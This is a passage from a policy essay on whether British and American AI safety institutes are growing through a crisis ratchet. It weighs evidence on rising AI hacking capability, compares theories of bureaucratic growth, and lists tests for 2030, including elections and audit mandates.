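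The two camps disagree about which mistake would be harder to correct. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe within a few years will worry most about a dangerous release, which no later law could undo, while people who doubt this will worry more about a permanent licensing system. Both have reason to object to a center that reports privately to the president, since it could be too weak to stop a dangerous model and still be used to pressure a company.

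### A danger that is still growing

Growth in an institute's budget is not yet evidence of a ratchet, because the danger is probably growing too. In the British institute's tests, the length of the hacking tasks that AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At the slower rate, the length grows about 23-fold in three years:

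2^(36 ÷ 8) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every eight months, it grows about 23-fold in three years. If it doubles every five months, it grows almost 150-fold. Nobody knows how much larger a testing institute should become in response to either change, so a budget that doubled over the same period could be wasteful or much too small.

These measurements come from the AI Security Institute, whose importance depends partly on the danger it measures. The institute describes this set of hacking tests as narrow, and an AI's ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into more harm. But METR, a research group outside government, has also found that progress on software tasks has sped up since 2024. Attacks outside the laboratory are also increasing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than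 in the previous six months combined.

Three years is also a short time to judge persistence. Three years after Congress created the 55 mph speed limit, nobody could have known that a national limit would last until 1995. The British institute has survived a change of governing party and a change of prime minister, and the American center has survived a hostile president. This is some evidence of durability, but neither has yet had to justify itself when people thought AI was becoming safer.

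### What to watch for by 2030

The clearest test of the crisis ratchet would be a fall in the danger, for instance because AI progress stalled for a few years or researchers found reliable ways to control advanced models. Higgs's account would gain support if the institutes then kept their budgets and powers with no new task to justify them, and would lose support if they shrank towards the size of an ordinary standards body. Without such a fall, even very rapid growth by 2030 would not settle the question.

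An offer of new powers would help test Niskanen's theory against Carpenter's. Suppose Parliament offered the British institute a large budget increase on condition that it license every leading model. If the institute mainly wanted money, it should accept, but if it was protecting its reputation, it might ask to remain an adviser, because it would be blamed for any dangerous model it approved. Researchers would need to see officials' private advice to ministers, since officials rarely refuse money in public.

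Policy feedback theory can be tested by looking at who defends the rules when someone proposes to cut them. The theory will gain support if American audits become compulsory and the audit firms lead the campaign to keep them. If the audits disappear with little opposition, six clients were probably too few to create an industry. Securitization would gain support if a government took exceptional measures, such as seizing a model without a court order, after persuading legislators that survival was at stake. Polls can test the voter-demand account, which predicts that budgets will fall within a few years of the public losing interest in AI.

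Researchers could check CEI's and Loesel's fears by comparing the reasons governments give for delaying a model with the dangers the institutes were founded to study. Delaying a model because it could help make a biological weapon would fit the original purpose, but delaying one because it criticised the president would clearly widen that purpose, even if the institute's budget had not grown.

Elections will provide two further tests. Britain must hold one by August 2029, and the United States will have a new president in January of that year. If the new president keeps the private reporting line, whether or not they criticised it as a candidate, it will look like a lasting gain for the presidency. If the center goes back to publishing its results under its own director, the present arrangement will look more like one president's preference.
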